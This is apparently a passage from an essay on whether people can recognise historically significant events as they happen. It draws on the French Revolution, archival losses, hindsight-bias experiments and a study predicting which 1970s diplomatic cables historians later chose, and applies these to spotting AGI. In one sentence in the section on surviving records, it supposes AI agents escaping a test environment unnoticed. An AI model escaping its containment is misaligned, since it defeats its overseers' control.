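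Sewell identifies several conditions that made this possible. The French word for "the people" meant both the whole nation, which the Assembly considered sovereign, and the common crowd, so speakers could treat the crowd's action as the nation's will. The Bastille was already a symbol of tyranny, because writers had for decades described it as a place where the government locked away innocent men. The battle also gave Paris martyrs. Jacques Godechot, whose history of the assault Sewell relies on, thinks the bloodless capture of the Invalides was the decisive military action, because it showed that royal troops would not resist. But the Invalides was not a symbol of tyranny, and hardly anyone remembers its capture.

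The consequences were also visible soon. Sewell argues that if the king had not backed down within three days, the new idea of revolution would not have emerged, whatever the attackers thought they were doing. The Assembly had the authority to declare what had happened, and it had a practical reason to do so because it wanted to keep the benefits of this riot while condemning others.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears that contemporaries can recognise important events. Their first judgement was wrong, and they corrected it only after the outcome began to emerge. They also helped make the assault significant by basing their own authority on it, so later historians who call it important are partly reporting what the Assembly did. Sewell's theory can't be used to estimate how often people miss important events, because his definition of a historical event excludes upheavals that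 nobody noticed. He defines a historical event as a sequence of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that durably transforms structures, by which he means both cultural ideas and the resources and powers that go with them.

People can even make history by misreading the events of their own time. In late July 1789, rumours of brigands destroying crops spread across the French countryside, and villagers armed themselves. Many asked their local lords to lead them. The Assembly, misled by alarming and incomplete reports, feared a general peasant rising against the nobility. On the night of 4 August it responded by abolishing feudal privileges, a reform that transformed French society.

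AI lacks some of the conditions that helped in 1789. Sewell, drawing on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, notes that people can tell an event from an uneventful happening only when it violates their expectations. If everyone expects a better AI model every few months, a large change might build up without any single day feeling like an event. AI also has no equivalent of the National Assembly, since a company that announces AGI has a stake in whether people believe it and cannot make others accept the claim. A sudden accident with many victims would be much more like the Bastille. People would probably decide quickly what it meant, even if it had little to do with the arrival of AGI.

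### Criteria of significance can disagree

History teachers have tried to spell out the criteria for judging an event's significance, which specialists often leave unstated. Geoffrey Partington proposed five in *The Idea of an Historical Education* (1980). Christine Counsell, writing for British history teachers in 2004, proposed five others that all begin with R. The table applies both lists to the fall of Saigon in April 1975, when North Vietnamese forces took the capital of South Vietnam and ended the Vietnam War.

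| Criterion | Question | The fall of Saigon |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (Partington) | Did it matter to people at the time? | Yes, in Vietnam and in Washington |
| Profundity (Partington) | How deeply did it affect people's lives? | Very deeply in South Vietnam, much less for most Americans |
| Quantity (Partington) | How many lives did it affect? | The whole of South Vietnam |
| Durability (Partington) | How long did the effects last? | For decades, as the Communist Party still governs a united Vietnam |
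| Relevance (Partington) | Does it help us to understand the present? | Yes for Vietnam, less clearly for the world economy |
| Remarkable (Counsell) | Did people remark on it, then or since? | Yes |
| Remembered (Counsell) | Has it had a place in collective memory? | Yes, especially the helicopter evacuation |
| Resonant (Counsell) | Do people compare it with other events? | Yes, including the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021 |
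| Resulting in change (Counsell) | Did it have consequences? | Yes in Vietnam, but perhaps few for American policy |
| Revealing (Counsell) | Does it tell us about something else in the period? | Yes, about the limits of American power |

Two rankings of the fall of South Vietnam show how much depends on the criterion. The Declassification Engine's *Machine Made History* describes how a team at Columbia University searched 1.7 million American diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1977 for bursts of traffic on particular subjects. After the team discarded two bursts that reflected office routine, the fall of South Vietnam ranked fourth. The team then asked Daniel Sargent, a historian of American foreign policy in the 1970s, to make his own ranking before seeing theirs. He placed it 31st out of 49.

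Sargent ranked events by their significance for later developments. He had considered judging them by the attention they attracted at the time, which is roughly what cable traffic measures, but decided that this was not enough. He marked Saigon down because he thought the war's outcome was already inevitable. He ranked the 1976 arrest of the Gang of Four, Mao Zedong's radical allies, seventh. Americans barely noticed the arrest, but it helped open the way to China's economic reforms.

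Sargent does not apply his criterion quite consistently. His second choice is a 1974 demand by developing countries for a new international economic order, which he acknowledges has since faded. He seems to have included it because the conflict between rich and poor countries shaped much of that decade. He also says his ranking reflects his view that economic interdependence, energy and human rights were displacing the Cold War. Another historian, perhaps a Vietnamese one, could use the same evidence and put Saigon first.

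An American diplomat who flagged the fall of Saigon as important in 1975 was therefore right about its importance to people at the time and wrong by Sargent's standard. We can't measure the diplomat's precision and recall until we choose a standard and say whose lives or policies count. The same applies to anyone listing important AI events today.

### Where evidence disappears

All of these methods need evidence to work on. The Haitian-American anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, in *Silencing the Past* (1995), identified four points at which people can lose or silence it:

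1. **Making sources.** Someone has to record what happened.
2. **Making archives.** Someone has to keep the records and arrange them.
3. **Making narratives.** Someone has to find them and use them in an account.
4. **Giving retrospective significance.** People have to treat the account as an important part of history.

Trouillot's main case was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and founded an independent state in 1804. He argued that most Europeans found this unthinkable even while it was happening. When news of the revolt reached France, the politician Jacques-Pierre Brissot argued that the reports must be false, because so many slaves could not have organised themselves so quickly. French politicians had taken nine days to recognise a revolution in Paris two years earlier, but they refused to recognise this one in France's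 richest colony. Historians then neglected the revolution for much of the next two centuries.

Carr gives a more ordinary example that involves all four points. When Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister, died in 1929, he left 300 boxes of papers. His secretary Bernhardt published a selection in three volumes of about 600 pages each. At the time, Stresemann's agreements with Western countries looked like triumphs, while his dealings with the Soviet Union seemed to have led nowhere, so Bernhardt gave those dealings a smaller place in the selection than they had held in Stresemann's work. In 1935 an English translator, Sutton, cut about a third of Bernhardt's selection, leaving almost nothing about the Soviet Union.

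We know about these cuts only because the British and American governments captured the original papers in 1945 and photographed them. If bombs had destroyed the boxes, Carr writes, nobody would have questioned the English version. Even the full collection has a bias from when the papers were written. Stresemann's records of hundreds of conversations with Soviet diplomats show him doing most of the talking and always arguing well.

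Older losses are harder to detect. Carr points out that what we know of Greece in the fifth century BC comes largely from a small group of Athenians, and that almost everything we know about medieval Europeans comes from chroniclers who worked in religion, considered it supremely important and recorded everything to do with it. Medieval Europeans may have been as devout as they appear, but the evidence that could show otherwise is lost.

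Electronic records have not solved the problem. The State Department began storing its cables electronically in 1973, and Allen and Connelly report in *Diplomatic History After the Big Bang* that a change of system corrupted more than 100,000 of them. Most cables from the first half of December 1975, when Indonesia invaded East Timor, are missing. So are 92% of those from June 1976, the month of the uprising in Soweto, South Africa. Officials withheld 13% of the surviving cables from 1973 and 24% of those from 1976.

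Archivists also deleted millions of other documents. They did not have enough staff to review everything, so they gave priority to what they guessed future historians would want. They deleted whole classes of cables about passports, visas, cultural exchanges and government-sponsored research, and their mistakes cannot be undone.

Even if archives kept more records, historians would still have to choose which ones to read. Allen and Connelly estimate that reading every cable from Henry Kissinger's few years as secretary of state would take well over a lifetime. The State Department produced about two billion emails while Hillary Clinton was secretary. Historians with too much to read depend on search terms, so they tend to find the subjects they already knew to look for. They could therefore miss an important event in a perfect archive of the 2020s.

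### What may survive from the years before AGI

Little is publicly known about which records AI laboratories keep. Several cases since 2020 show losses or gaps at each of Trouillot's points, but also some unusually good preservation.

A training run produces logs automatically, but a decision made in conversation leaves a record only if someone writes it down. Companies also publish less than they once did about how they build their systems. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training and how the dataset was built. OpenAI cited competition and safety. It may still have this information, and if so, the information could become public one day, as Wohlstetter's manuscript on Pearl Harbor did when the Pentagon eventually released it.

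Deletion is worse, and outsiders may never learn of it. In 2024, court documents revealed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 model. The public learned of this only because authors had sued the company. OpenAI said it had stopped using the collections. The researchers who had assembled them had left by then, so a historian can no longer check exactly what the model learned from.

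Lawsuits are becoming a valuable but slanted source on the industry. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed private emails among its founders from the years after 2015, many of them about money and control of the organisation. A historian who relied on these emails might conclude that OpenAI's leaders thought about little except who would be in charge, much as the chroniclers' records make medieval people look uniformly devout. Lawyers ask for documents that help them win, so technical discussions that no one had a reason to sue over would be missing.

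Courts can also force companies to preserve records. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. These conversations would be unusually good evidence of how people used AI, which is what Edgerton would most want to know, but many users had good reasons to want them deleted.

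The models may survive better than the accounts of how people made them. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can in principle run the model again. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses heavily inside the company, but not every failed experiment. The weights could still be lost if the company closed and nobody took over the files. Openly released weights are better protected against loss because other people hold copies.

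A historian with only a model's weights could not reproduce what users experienced in 2026. The model's behaviour also depended on its instructions, the software around it and the tools it could use, and a company may change these without keeping the earlier versions.

Accident reports have a different bias. The AI Incident Database, a public collection started in 2020, draws heavily on news reports, so it is more likely to include failures that outsiders saw. July's attack hit another company, Hugging Face, which could describe what had happened. If agents had escaped from a test environment without reaching anyone else, only the laboratory that ran them might know.

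Much of the discussion of AI takes place on public web pages, which disappear quickly. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has copies of many pages, but it cannot copy private messages or internal documents.

These gaps could bias later accounts of the transition. Historians would know when companies released models and might assume the abilities first appeared then, although employees could have been using those models for months. They would know more about successful methods than about failed ones. They might also lose the internal forecasts that proved wrong, since employees have more reason to keep and quote the ones that came true. People who had made lucky guesses would then seem to have understood what was happening.

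## Experiments on hindsight

Psychologists can test whether knowing an outcome makes earlier events look clearer than the evidence justifies. They can give people the same account of events but tell them different outcomes, including false ones. Historians can't easily do this, because everyone who studies Pearl Harbor knows that Japan attacked it.

### Four endings to one war

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes doing this with students at two Israeli universities. They read a passage of about 150 words on a war they were unlikely to know about, which began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage did not clearly favour either side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and the British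 officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage with a final sentence that stated an outcome as fact, and each group got a different outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage. These are the average answers of 100 English-speaking students, with 20 in each group:

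| Outcome in the final sentence | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate without peace settlement | Stalemate with peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate without peace settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with peace settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

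All the students read the same few facts, but the highest figure for each of the four incompatible outcomes comes from the group that read it had happened. The British actually won, but students who read that the Gurkhas had won thought a Gurkha victory had been almost twice as likely as students who read no outcome did.

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with Hebrew-speaking students and with three other cases: a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. Students gave an outcome a higher probability when it had been reported to them in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of those who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

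The students also rated each fact's relevance to the outcome on a seven-point scale. The officers' hard-won caution scored 4.3 among Hebrew-speaking students who read no outcome, 5.8 among those who read that the British had won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Wohlstetter had written that it is much easier to sort signals from noise after an event. Fischhoff, who quotes her, showed that people sort signals from noise to fit the outcome they are given, even if it never happened.

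Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is not always a mistake. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, replacing each one. The first four are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. If she started out thinking every mix was equally likely, her estimate of the chance of blue should rise from 50% to 57% after the fifth draw, because that draw is evidence about the mix. The students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from the outcome. No one can say what the right probability of a British victory was, so the first experiment alone can't show how much of the change was bias.

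Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students, all of whom read an outcome, to answer as they would have if they had not known it. He estimated the right answers from the students who really had not known. The 80 students still rated the reported outcomes an average of 9.2 points too high, almost as much as when students had not tried to ignore the outcomes. The average rise this time was only about one point for the Gurkha war, compared with about 12 points for the other three cases, a difference Fischhoff thought was due to chance.

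In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had not. They credited the other students with foresight those students did not have. This experiment is the closest of the three to a historian's position.

### Misremembered forecasts of Nixon's visits

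*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memories of their own forecasts. In 1972, Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to Beijing, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong, and 15 of his visit to Moscow, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates and then say which events they believed had happened.

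When students misremembered their forecasts for events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of them mostly remembered the forecasts as higher than they were. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered them as lower, which could easily be chance. On the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a forecast of 50% was remembered as about 73% if the student believed the event had happened, and about 39% otherwise. Some of the answers were guesses, because the researchers told students who could not remember a forecast to give the one they would have made.

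The students' original forecasts were generally accurate but too confident about unlikely events. They had given some events no chance, yet later believed that 10% of these had happened. Hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened, so most of the big surprises had disappeared from the forecasts as they remembered them.

This makes it harder to learn from a surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who assigned an event a 30% chance but remembers assigning it 50%. She resolves to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and the next event she assigns a 30% chance catches her unprepared again. A chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applies the result to intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

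### How large the bias is

In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that, depending on the task, the bias would change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, and possibly none.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't know it. The two reviews agree more closely than they seem to, since the other review's correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. Only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished, so the true average may be smaller if researchers tend not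 to publish failures to find the bias.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an average effect of 0.60 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint called *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its wording is very close to the Brazilian preprint's, so the two may report the same data.

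The Brazilian result is a good reason not to treat 0.60 as a constant, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the bias exists, since many other studies have found it with other tasks. The bias may vary with how much people already know. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) mentions a comparison across four continents that found the bias in every sample except the German and Dutch ones, possibly because those participants knew the material better.

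Some of the bias seems to be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which people learned facts about some objects and then misremembered their earlier estimates for other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved. A historian could likewise understand a period better than people did at the time and, for the same reason, find it harder to see how little information those people had.

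### Three claims that hindsight can distort

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. The examples in the table are hypothetical cases of someone looking back after AGI has arrived.

| Component | Example | What could test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said in 2026 that AGI was close." | What the person wrote in 2026 |
| Inevitability | "AGI was bound to come from those methods." | Evidence about how else things could have gone |
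| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen." | How well the person, and others with the same information, predicted it |

A person can show one of the three components without another. For example, someone may accurately recall giving AGI a 20% chance and still think its arrival was inevitable. Roese and Vohs acknowledge that there have been few experiments on how separate the components are.

They also think each has partly different causes. Memory distortion comes mainly from people forgetting an earlier estimate and rebuilding it from what they now know. Belief in inevitability comes mainly from constructing an explanation, and better explanations strengthen the bias. A surprising outcome can therefore look inevitable once people find a satisfying cause for it. This is awkward for historians, whose job is partly to provide such explanations.

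People's judgments of how foreseeable an event was depend partly on how they want to see themselves. After a failure they could have prevented, people tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming. Bystanders are more likely to say that they knew it would happen. If an AI system caused a serious accident, its developers might therefore underestimate how foreseeable it had been, while their critics might overestimate it.

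The bias grows with time, and it can also distort people's memory of when they became confident. Roese and Vohs describe a 2009 experiment in which people watched events unfold, repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome, and then tried to reproduce their estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered the overall pattern well but placed it too early, as though they had become confident sooner. The events lasted less than a minute, but if the same thing happens over years, people will remember recognising a transition earlier than they did, even if they correctly remember which developments persuaded them.

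### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. According to Wu and colleagues, repeated testing with feedback did not significantly reduce it either. As a remedy, Roese and Vohs recommend considering how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study, some physicians who knew the correct diagnosis of a case had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their bias but did not remove it.

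Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective, but Wu and colleagues, writing in the same year, found the evidence "decidedly mixed". Of the 18 questions they counted across five studies, the bias fell significantly on 10 and rose significantly on two. An earlier meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which covered attempts to reduce the bias in general, found no significant effect. The evidence seems to support the more cautious view that the method often helps but can't be assumed to have worked.

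Trying to think of too many alternatives can backfire. Someone who has to find ten ways events might have gone differently will struggle, and may conclude that the outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. A historian of AI might ask only what would have happened if large neural networks had stopped improving in 2020, or if governments had restricted the supply of chips.

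Written forecasts address memory distortion, because anyone can compare what people remember predicting with what they wrote. Records of people's reasoning may also help. Wu and colleagues cite a small 1987 study in which people showed less bias when they could see what they had written before they knew the outcome. But a written forecast can't correct the belief that the outcome was inevitable. A person who sees that she gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance can still decide that she should have given it 90%.

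Wu and colleagues found another promising way to reduce hindsight bias. In their experiments, some people judged whether a blurred photograph contained a person. Others, who had already seen the sharp version, guessed how many of the first group had said yes. They guessed too high when the photograph did contain a person. Their bias fell when the researchers showed them where the first group had looked. Reading the newspapers and reports that contemporaries read might help historians similarly, although an archive does not show which passages those readers noticed.

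Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham linked expertise to less bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined it more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs, who compare the two results, suggest that expertise helps when experts get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Historians of a technological transition get little such feedback because they cannot rerun the transition.

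### From short passages to history

Fischhoff's results show that a past event can look clear even when the evidence for it was weak. In his first experiment, students who had not read the outcome gave the true one an average probability of 27% across the four cases, close to the 25% they would have given by treating all four possible outcomes as equally likely. The passages contained little information about what would happen, yet knowing the outcome made people think they would have predicted it.

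Even if the signs of AGI in the 2020s seem obvious to people in 2040, they would need evidence from the 2020s to show that people at the time were careless. Such evidence could be that an official received a specific warning, understood it and did nothing, or that others with the same information made much better forecasts.

But hindsight bias can occur even when there was a real signal. Students' forecasts of Nixon's visits were generally accurate, and the students still remembered them as better than they were. The bias also appeared when people had almost no evidence, so we can't use it to judge whether contemporaries had useful evidence. Dismissing every later account of early warnings as hindsight is therefore as much a mistake as believing them all.

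Historical research differs from the laboratory tasks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the bias. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire and had no reason to question what they had read. Historians can spend years with documents written before anyone knew the outcome, and other historians criticise their conclusions. But historians usually write long after the event and look for a coherent explanation, both of which tend to increase the bias. They can also pass the bias on to their readers. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that the distortion in a written account was directly related to the writer's own bias, and that reading such an account could increase the reader's bias.

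Fischhoff's students also had an easier task than people in 1814. He took the Gurkha passage from E. L. Woodward's history *The Age of Reform*, so a historian who knew that the British had won had already picked out the facts. Fischhoff himself had narrowed the possible outcomes to four. People at the time had to find the relevant facts among everything else they heard and think of the possible outcomes themselves. The experiments therefore leave out much of what made the period hard to interpret.

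The experiments are also better evidence of how people judge outcomes than of how they judge significance. The students estimated who would win a war and which facts affected the result, but nobody asked them whether the war would matter to later historians.

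## Diplomatic cables and news lists tested against later judgement

Diplomats mark some messages as more important than others, though they rarely say whether historians will care about them. Decades later, historians choose a few of the messages to publish. Risi and colleagues compared the two judgements for nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. The comparison is probably the best test so far of how well contemporaries can guess an event's significance, which Danto argued they cannot know.

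### Two judgements on the same cable

In an ideal test, experts would rate the importance of every event as it happened, and decades later another team would rate the same events by the same rules. Nobody has such ratings, so the researchers used 1,952,029 cables sent between the State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Most concern routine business such as officials' travel plans, so the collection includes many of the trivial events that histories leave out.

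The later judgement comes from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American foreign policy. The State Department's historians compile it decades after the events from cables, memoranda, telephone transcripts and other papers. They chose 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%.

The researchers had to infer how important senders considered their cables. Two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables, and the team identified 22 kinds of label that seemed to indicate this. "Cherokee", for example, meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. The researchers gave each label a weight by hand and added up a cable's weights to get its score. "Cherokee", a "secret" classification or an "eyes only" instruction raised the score, while labels for routine or administrative business lowered it.

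The score is an imperfect measure of what senders thought would matter to history. A diplomat may classify a cable as secret to protect a source, or mark it urgent because someone has to act quickly. But the score is still informative, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia.

### A model in place of the Ideal Chronicler

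Danto's Chronicler knows everything about the present, so testing Danto's argument requires a better observer than the average diplomat. Risi and colleagues built a machine-learning model that used the cables' text and all their labels, including 1,749 subject tags and more than 33,000 descriptors. To make the text usable, they ran a program that found 500 topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together, and measured how much of each topic a cable contained. The model was a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it.

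The researchers trained the model on cables from 1973–1978, each labelled by whether historians had chosen it. They then used the model to estimate the probability that historians would choose each cable from 1979.

The model was trained on choices that historians made much later, which gave it information about their tastes that nobody had in 1979. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume XXVIII* (2016), for example, came out at least 35 years after the events it covers. But the model fell far short of the Chronicler in other ways. Its only information about events came from the cables, and it could detect that a cable was about Iran without interpreting what the cable said. We shouldn't treat its results as the limit of what a well-informed person could have done.

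### What the flags caught in 1979

The test covered 321,654 cables from 1979. Historians later chose 168 of them, a base rate of 0.05%, or about one in 1,900.

| | Senders' score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and later chosen | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |
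| Hits expected from as many random flags | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A cable that the senders' score flagged was about 42 times as likely as a random cable to be one the historians chose, and a cable that the model flagged was about 260 times as likely. But someone who read every cable the senders' score flagged would have found 44 false alarms for every hit, and would still have missed nine-tenths of the cables the historians chose.

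The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a gloomier view of the senders in the Star Tribune's *We're living in historic times. Or are we?* (2019). He concluded that they did better than chance, but not by much, because the highest-scoring cables were only slightly more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the official record. The difference across the whole period was four percentage points, which is about 45 times the average cable's 0.09% chance of entering the record. Sunstein is right that a high-scoring cable was unlikely to enter the record, but a high score was still a very good reason to read that cable before the others.

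To compare the two methods with a single number, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 when there are no errors and low if either precision or recall is low. The 1979 counts give 0.04 for the senders' score and 0.15 for the model, roughly a fourfold difference. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) compares 0.05 with 0.14, but the 0.05 covers all seven years. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods perform, because the researchers set each cut-off for flagging a cable at the level that gave the best F1 on the test cables themselves. Nobody in 1979 could have known that level.

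The two methods also found mostly different cables. Together they caught 41 of the 168 cables that historians chose, or 24%, but only three of the 41 were caught by both. Those three were among 32 cables that both methods flagged, a success rate no better than the model's usual one. A sender's high score therefore did not noticeably improve the odds for a cable the model had already flagged, although 32 cables are too few to be sure.

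### Why more noise makes the task harder

Risi and colleagues tested the senders' score again on smaller samples with a smaller share of unimportant cables. In the easiest version, historians had chosen half the cables. The table compares the results with those from flagging every cable, which gives perfect recall.

| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 from the senders' score |
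|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The senders' score looks excellent in the first row and very poor in the last because the number of other cables grows, while the senders' labels stay the same. In 1979, the score flagged 10% of the chosen cables, or 17 hits, and 0.23% of the others. With only 168 others, there would have been less than half a false alarm on average, for a precision of about 98%. With 16,800 others, there would have been about 39 false alarms and a precision of 30%. There were actually 321,486 others, which produced 753 false alarms.

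The Chronicler's task is difficult mainly because many events look important and aren't. The researchers conclude that the task looks overwhelming because the world contains vastly more events than even their collection records. This goes a little too far. Adding events lowers precision only if some of them are tempting to flag, and most unrecorded events, such as a clerk's lunch, would add few false alarms because nobody would think they were historically important.

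Picking the one that will turn out to matter from a pair of AI announcements is much easier than picking the important ones from a whole year. An observer who does well at the first task may still do badly at the second.

Archivists can tolerate many false alarms because the model still saves them a great deal of reading. Scientific American reports that a version tuned for them discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those that historians had chosen. At those rates, an archivist with the 1979 cables would have about 12,900 left to read, including about 134 of the 168 that historians chose. That is about one in 96, which would be far too low for a useful list of predictions.

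### Secret cables that came to nothing

Risi and colleagues read the 25 false alarms with the highest senders' scores. Almost all were secret, and many carried the Cherokee label or were marked "flash", meaning extremely urgent. The top two reported highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model correctly rejected both, largely because it used the cables' topics and gave more weight to political negotiations and military strategy. Its most confident correct choice was a cable about talks between ministers on independence for Namibia.

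The model also gave a very high rank to a cable called "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge", which had no urgent label and went to many readers. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq that year and later fought two wars against the United States. The high rank may reflect historians' hindsight rather than the model's foresight, because some of the historians who selected the training cables probably did so after those wars, when they had a reason to notice Iraq.

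Of the cables that historians chose, the model gave the second-lowest score to a short message about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The sender had marked the message as administrative and had not classified it. No other chosen cable was like it, so its subject did not feature prominently in any of the 500 topics. Risi and colleagues say that scholars can now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

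Someone who followed the courts and the press at the time could have guessed that a review of the policy on gay employees might interest historians. The department had dismissed 600 people on morals charges by the end of 1950, according to *The Lavender Scare* (2015) from ADST, an organisation that collects diplomats' recollections. In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissing a federal employee. Time's *Sexes* later reported that the Foreign Service had officially ended its discrimination. The sender labelled the message as office business, which it was, but the labels did not show that it was part of a wider change.

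The message also illustrates how a model that learns from historians' past choices will tend to miss a subject that has only just begun to interest them. Historians' interests may shift especially often during a technological transition.

### How far the design affects the result

A long negotiation can produce hundreds of cables, of which historians need to publish only a few, so a cable they left out may still concern an important event. When Risi and colleagues read the model's 173 false alarms, they found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its hits. Counting those 83 as correct raises the model's precision from 13.5% to 55% but leaves its recall at 16%. Most of the cables it flagged would then concern something that mattered, and its main weakness would be the events it missed.

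It's hard to say how much of this improvement to accept. The researchers also counted a flagged cable as correct if its text was similar enough to a chosen cable's, and precision barely changed. Two cables can share a subject without sharing many words, so the checks don't contradict each other. The researchers did not recount the 753 false alarms from the senders' score in the same way. Most of the highest-scoring cables concerned major events, so the senders may also have judged importance better than the table suggests.

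Searching for bursts of traffic, as the Columbia team did to rank events, avoids the problem of duplicates because many cables about one crisis show up as a single burst. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents*, Gao, Goetz and colleagues (2017) looked for short periods when the share of cables on a country or subject rose well above its average. The coup in Cyprus in July 1974 produced a clear burst, while cables about Finland show none. But traffic also rises every year for the United Nations General Assembly, whether or not anything important happens there, and a single message about hiring policy would never register as a burst.

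The choice of judges also matters. The official historians want to record "major foreign policy decisions and actions", according to the Office of the Historian's *Structure and Scope of the Foreign Relations Series*. An event could transform a country without involving an important American decision. Even if it did involve one, a White House memorandum might document the decision better than a cable, and the cable would then count as a false alarm. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that inclusion depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians.

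Those historians probably did not read all 1.95 million cables. If they began with senior officials' papers, they were more likely to find cables that senders had marked for those officials' attention. The senders' labels would then have influenced which cables entered the record, and the test would overstate the senders' foresight.

We also don't know how well any forecaster could have done. Suppose two equally qualified historians each chose 168 cables from 1979 and agreed on half of them. Even a forecaster who predicted the first historian's choices perfectly would score only 50% for precision and recall against the second. Risi and colleagues ask whether historians would agree with one another more than they agree with the model, but did not test this. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the error comes from failing to foresee events and how much from historians' differing interests.

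Some cables are missing from the test. The declassified collection has no Top Secret cables, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), and officials have released only basic details of another 410,539. About 5% of those were classified as secret, almost the same share as among the released cables. The withheld cables don't look unusually sensitive on that measure, although officials presumably had reasons to withhold at least some of them.

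### Could a language model do better?

A modern language model could consider what a cable says instead of just its topics, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with one. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) applies such models to cables for a different purpose. It draws on more than 100,000 cables from WikiLeaks to test whether models can predict the level of secrecy officials assigned to each one. Officials chose that level when they wrote the cable, so predicting it doesn't require foresight.

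It would be difficult to repeat the test fairly with a model trained on recent text. That text includes many accounts of the Iranian Revolution and the wars in Iraq, so the model's choices for 1979 would reflect hindsight. One solution is to train a model only on old text. The *'history' directory* on gwern.net lists two projects that develop historical language models. One is talkie, which Levine and colleagues introduced in 2026 as a "vintage" model from 1930. Researchers could ask such a model to rate the events of 1930 and compare its answers with what historians have written since.

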